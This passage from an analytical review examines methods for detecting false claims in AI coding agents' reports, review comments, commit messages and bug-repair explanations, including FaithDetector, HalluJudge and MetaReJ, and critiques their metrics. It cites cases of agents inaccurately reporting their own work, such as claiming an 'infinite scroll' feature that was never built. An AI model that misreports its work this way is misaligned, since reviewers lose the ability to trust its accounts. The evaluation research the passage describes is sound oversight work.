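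At these rates, the plain request missed about 190 of roughly 480 unfaithful claims, while FaithDetector missed about 60. In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but users had to press a "Load more" button to see more entries. FaithDetector caught this, but the plain request did not. FaithDetector was sometimes too strict. It rejected one claim, that an installation command had created a certain file, because nobody had checked for the file afterwards, even though the command normally creates it.

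The improvement may not come from the categories. A model given the plain request can name a few problems and stop, and the scoring counts any claim it doesn't mention as not flagged, whereas FaithDetector has to go through the claims one by one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the categories. A third version that lists every claim but has no categories would isolate it. The categories and the test reports also come from different sessions of the same collection, SWE-chat, so FaithDetector may do worse on other agents' reports.

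For most of the false claims, the records from before the report were enough to reveal the problem. Missing information therefore probably doesn't explain most of these errors, unless the relevant records had dropped out of the agent's context. But GPT-6 Astra is newer than the agents that wrote the reports, so its success at finding the errors doesn't show that those agents could have found their own. Having each agent's own model check the report would be more informative.

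### Checking comments against a diff

*HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared review comments with diffs at the software company Atlassian. Three models wrote 143 comments on 97 pull requests. Annotators labeled 32 of the comments as hallucinated, meaning the diff did not support at least one claim in the comment.

The researchers then tried four prompts for a model acting as judge. With the simplest, the judge rated how well the diff supported the comment, from 0 (fully) to 4 (not at all). With the most elaborate, called "tree of thought", the judge had to argue that the comment fitted the diff, argue that it didn't, match each sentence to lines of code, and consider whether the comment went beyond what the diff could show. With Gemini 3, the elaborate prompt reached an F1 of 0.85. The simple prompt reached 0.82 and cost an average of $0.009 per comment, about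 half a cent less. GPT-5.1's best F1 was 0.76.

The 0.85 probably doesn't mean that the judge caught 85% of the hallucinated comments. The reported recall is also 0.85, but catching 27 of the 32 hallucinated comments would give 0.84 and catching 28 would give 0.88. The scores may be averages over hallucinated and sound comments. Such averages can be high even if the judge misses many hallucinations, because a judge that accepted every comment would already be right about 111 of the 143.

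Tantithamthavorn and colleagues also compared the judge's verdicts with developers' reactions to 557 other comments. Developers had given a thumbs-up to 66% of all these comments and to 67–72% of those the judge accepted, depending on the prompt and model, so the judge's approval hardly predicted theirs. The reactions are also weak evidence about accuracy, since developers can dislike a comment that is true.

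A judge's explanation of another model's error can suggest an experiment. In one case, a comment recommended calling `isPresent()` on a value, which works only if the value is a Java `Optional` (a container that may be empty). The diff called `.length()` on the same value, so it had to be a string. The judge caught the error and suggested that the reviewing model had confused the value with the result of the surrounding method, which does return an `Optional`. A researcher could test this guess by changing the method's return type, generating the comment again, and checking whether the advice about `isPresent()` disappears.

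### Messages falsified on purpose

Researchers can also create inconsistent messages, which lets them control the type of error. For *CodeFuse-CommitEval*, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 alter human-written commit messages in one of seven ways. Claude then wrote its own message from the diff. The researchers kept an altered message only if Claude judged its own message to agree with the original and disagree with the altered version. In a manual check of 700 altered messages, 694 were inconsistent with the code.

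Six open-weight models then classified each message as matching its diff or not. The table gives the share of altered messages they detected with the basic prompt. The examples are invented and apply the alterations to the message "Add length check to parse_header in parser.c".

| What was altered | Example | Average of six models | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| File | "... in lexer.c" | 72.8% | 91.0% |
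| Component | "Add length check to the logging module" | 69.0% | 91.5% |
| Extra change added | "Add length checks to parse_header and parse_body" | 66.1% | 94.3% |
| Operation | "Remove length check from parse_header" | 65.7% | 82.3% |
| Real change left out | A message that mentions only one of two changes | 64.0% | 84.7% |
| Function name | "Add length check to parse_footer" | 61.4% | 82.2% |
| Purpose | "... to make parsing faster" | 47.0% | 67.4% |

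The models most often missed messages that stated a false purpose. Zhang and colleagues appear to have swapped two labels when they report an average recall of 85.95% for inconsistent messages and a specificity of 63.8% for consistent ones. That recall is higher than the detection rates for the seven types suggest. For gpt-oss-20B, the average of those rates, weighted by number of messages, is 79.92%, exactly the figure in its "specificity" column. If the labels are swapped, the models caught 63.8% of the inconsistent messages and accepted 85.95% of the consistent ones.

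gpt-oss-20B had the highest overall accuracy with this prompt, but if 5% of messages were inconsistent, fewer than 30% of its warnings would be correct.

The false "both" in the parser example is an extra change, and Kimi-K2 caught 94.3% of those. Real cases are probably harder to catch. In the filtering, 64% of the human originals passed, but only 27% of the messages with an extra change did. Claude probably judged many of the rest equivalent to its own accurate message, which would have removed the subtler errors from the test.

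When the prompt also included 20 unchanged lines around each edit, five of the six models caught fewer extra changes, and the rate for Mistral Small fell from 44.9% to 22.3%. The models may have treated some of the unchanged code as part of the change. For the parser, however, the additional lines might include parse_body and show that it has no check.

### Describing the requirement and the code separately

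A checker can also reject correct code. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, gave three models task descriptions with correct Python solutions and asked whether the code met the requirement. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the solutions when it only had to answer yes or no. It accepted 22.0% when the prompt also asked for an explanation, and 11.0% when it asked for both an explanation and a repair. The other two models' acceptance rates fell much less.

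The prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation. If GPT-4o answered in that order, its explanation can't have caused the wrong verdict. The request for an explanation must have made the difference, perhaps because it implied that something was wrong with the code. When GPT-4o explained a wrong "no", it was justifying an answer it had already given, and any fault it named was not a real failure to meet the requirement.

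Jin and Chen reduced these errors with a prompt that has the model first summarize what the program should do, including its boundary conditions, then describe what the code does, and finally compare the two point by point. The table gives the share of correct solutions each model accepted with the yes/no prompt and with this one. MBPP and QuixBugs are two more sets of small programs.

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
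|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.4% → 85.4% | 63.7% → 68.9% | 62.5% → 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.1% → 73.8% | 66.5% → 62.5% | 72.5% → 85.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.0% → 78.0% | 56.9% → 62.7% | 80.0% → 82.5% |

Most results improved with the new prompt, but every solution in this measure was correct, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100%. The prompt may have made the models more careful or just more lenient. A test for reviewers would need to include incomplete solutions, such as a parser with one of its two checks missing.

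For the parser, the model would first write that two functions need a check and then that parse_header has one. Comparing the two statements should show that a check is missing. However, the issue report is still in the context when the model describes the code, so the model could still write "both" in that description. A safer version would use three calls, one to describe the issue given only the issue report, one to describe the code change given only the diff, and one to compare the two descriptions.

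### Asking about altered versions of the bug

Nguyen Tung and colleagues took a different approach with MetaReJ, which looks for contradictions in what a model says about a bug. They tested it on the 1,756 repair explanations they had labeled. For each repair, MetaReJ works as follows:

1. Software makes altered versions of the buggy program. Some keep the same behavior, for example by rewriting a chain of conditions as nested ones. Others change the behavior, for example by replacing `>=` with `>`.
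2. Tests filter these versions. A version that is meant to behave the same must fail the same tests as the original, and a version with changed behavior must fail different ones.
3. The model that made the repair sees its original patch and explains how to fix each altered version.
4. The same model then judges whether each new explanation would also fix the original bug. It should answer "yes" for versions with the same behavior and "no" for the others.

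MetaReJ uses five versions of each kind and calculates the share of answers that go against expectation, counting each "not sure" as half. If the share is above 0.5, it flags the original explanation as incorrect. The average share was 0.10 for correct explanations and 0.73 for incorrect ones.

Across three repair systems, MetaReJ had an average precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.64, so its warnings were usually right, but it missed about a third of the incorrect explanations. But about 69% of the explanations were incorrect, so flagging every explanation would already give a precision of about 0.69. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for this imbalance and is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection, averaged 0.39. The best competing method scored between 0.09 and 0.17, depending on the system. Two of the systems used CodeLlama 13B and the third used GPT-4o, so newer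 models may give different results.

In most of the misses that Nguyen Tung and colleagues analyzed, the model consistently gave the same wrong diagnosis, so consistency is weak evidence that an explanation is true. Some apparent contradictions may also not be real. An altered program can contain both the original bug and the new one, so an explanation that covers both could reasonably apply to the original program.

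MetaReJ also doesn't test whether an explanation fits the diff. Its prompts include the original patch but not the original explanation, so if the model had written "the header copy" instead of "both copies", the prompts and score would be the same. MetaReJ measures whether the model's understanding of the bug is stable, and uses that to infer whether the explanation is likely to be right. A model could correctly identify an unchecked length as the cause of the overflow, pass, and still claim a guard in parse_body that it never added.

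MetaReJ keeps the patch and varies the program, whereas the diff-swap test keeps the issue and varies the patch. A contradiction in MetaReJ can reveal a weak diagnosis, but it can't show whether the model took a false claim about its patch from the issue report.

One of their examples shows why the fit between explanation and patch needs its own check. A Java function compared two strings case-insensitively by converting both to upper case. A repair system explained that this would cause a stack overflow, a crash from using up the memory reserved for function calls. Its patch added a second comparison in lower case, which would not prevent such a crash. MetaReJ correctly flagged the explanation, but a reader could also have noticed this mismatch.

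### What the diff alone leaves out

A summary written from the diff alone can't copy from the issue report, and it is often good enough for an ordinary commit message. Claude wrote messages this way for Zhang and colleagues and judged that 64% of them matched the developer's. These matches don't show that the diffs contained the developers' reasons, because the messages in the final data set averaged 85 characters, and many short messages probably say little beyond what changed.

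One altered message described a commit to the database Apache Doris that removed a debugging hook. The hook could make a function return zero instead of the number of bytes written. The developer removed it because it could trigger a bug, but the altered message said the purpose was "improved monitoring". The checkers accepted this false purpose with every prompt Zhang and colleagues tried. In the printed example, gpt-oss-20B reasoned that the count would be more accurate without the hook, which is a sensible inference from the code. Reading the diff more carefully would not have revealed the real purpose, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that many purposes are impossible to infer from a diff.

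*HalluJudge* treats any claim that the diff doesn't support as a hallucination. This strict standard is reasonable for claims about what the code does, but it would also reject a true reason for a change, such as "We added the check because a customer's router sends overlong headers." If developers rewarded models for meeting this standard, the models might learn to leave out reasons altogether.

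A tool could instead show the two kinds of information separately. For the parser, it could print the diff summary "Adds a length check to parse_header" next to the issue's statement that parse_header and parse_body both copy without a check. A reviewer would see at once that the diff doesn't fix parse_body. Neither text would show whether the model left parse_body alone on purpose, forgot it, or tried to change it and failed. The action log might contain a failed edit, and a debugger run like those AutoSD records might show that parse_body receives overlong messages. But if the model never tried to edit parse_body, none of these records would show the reason.
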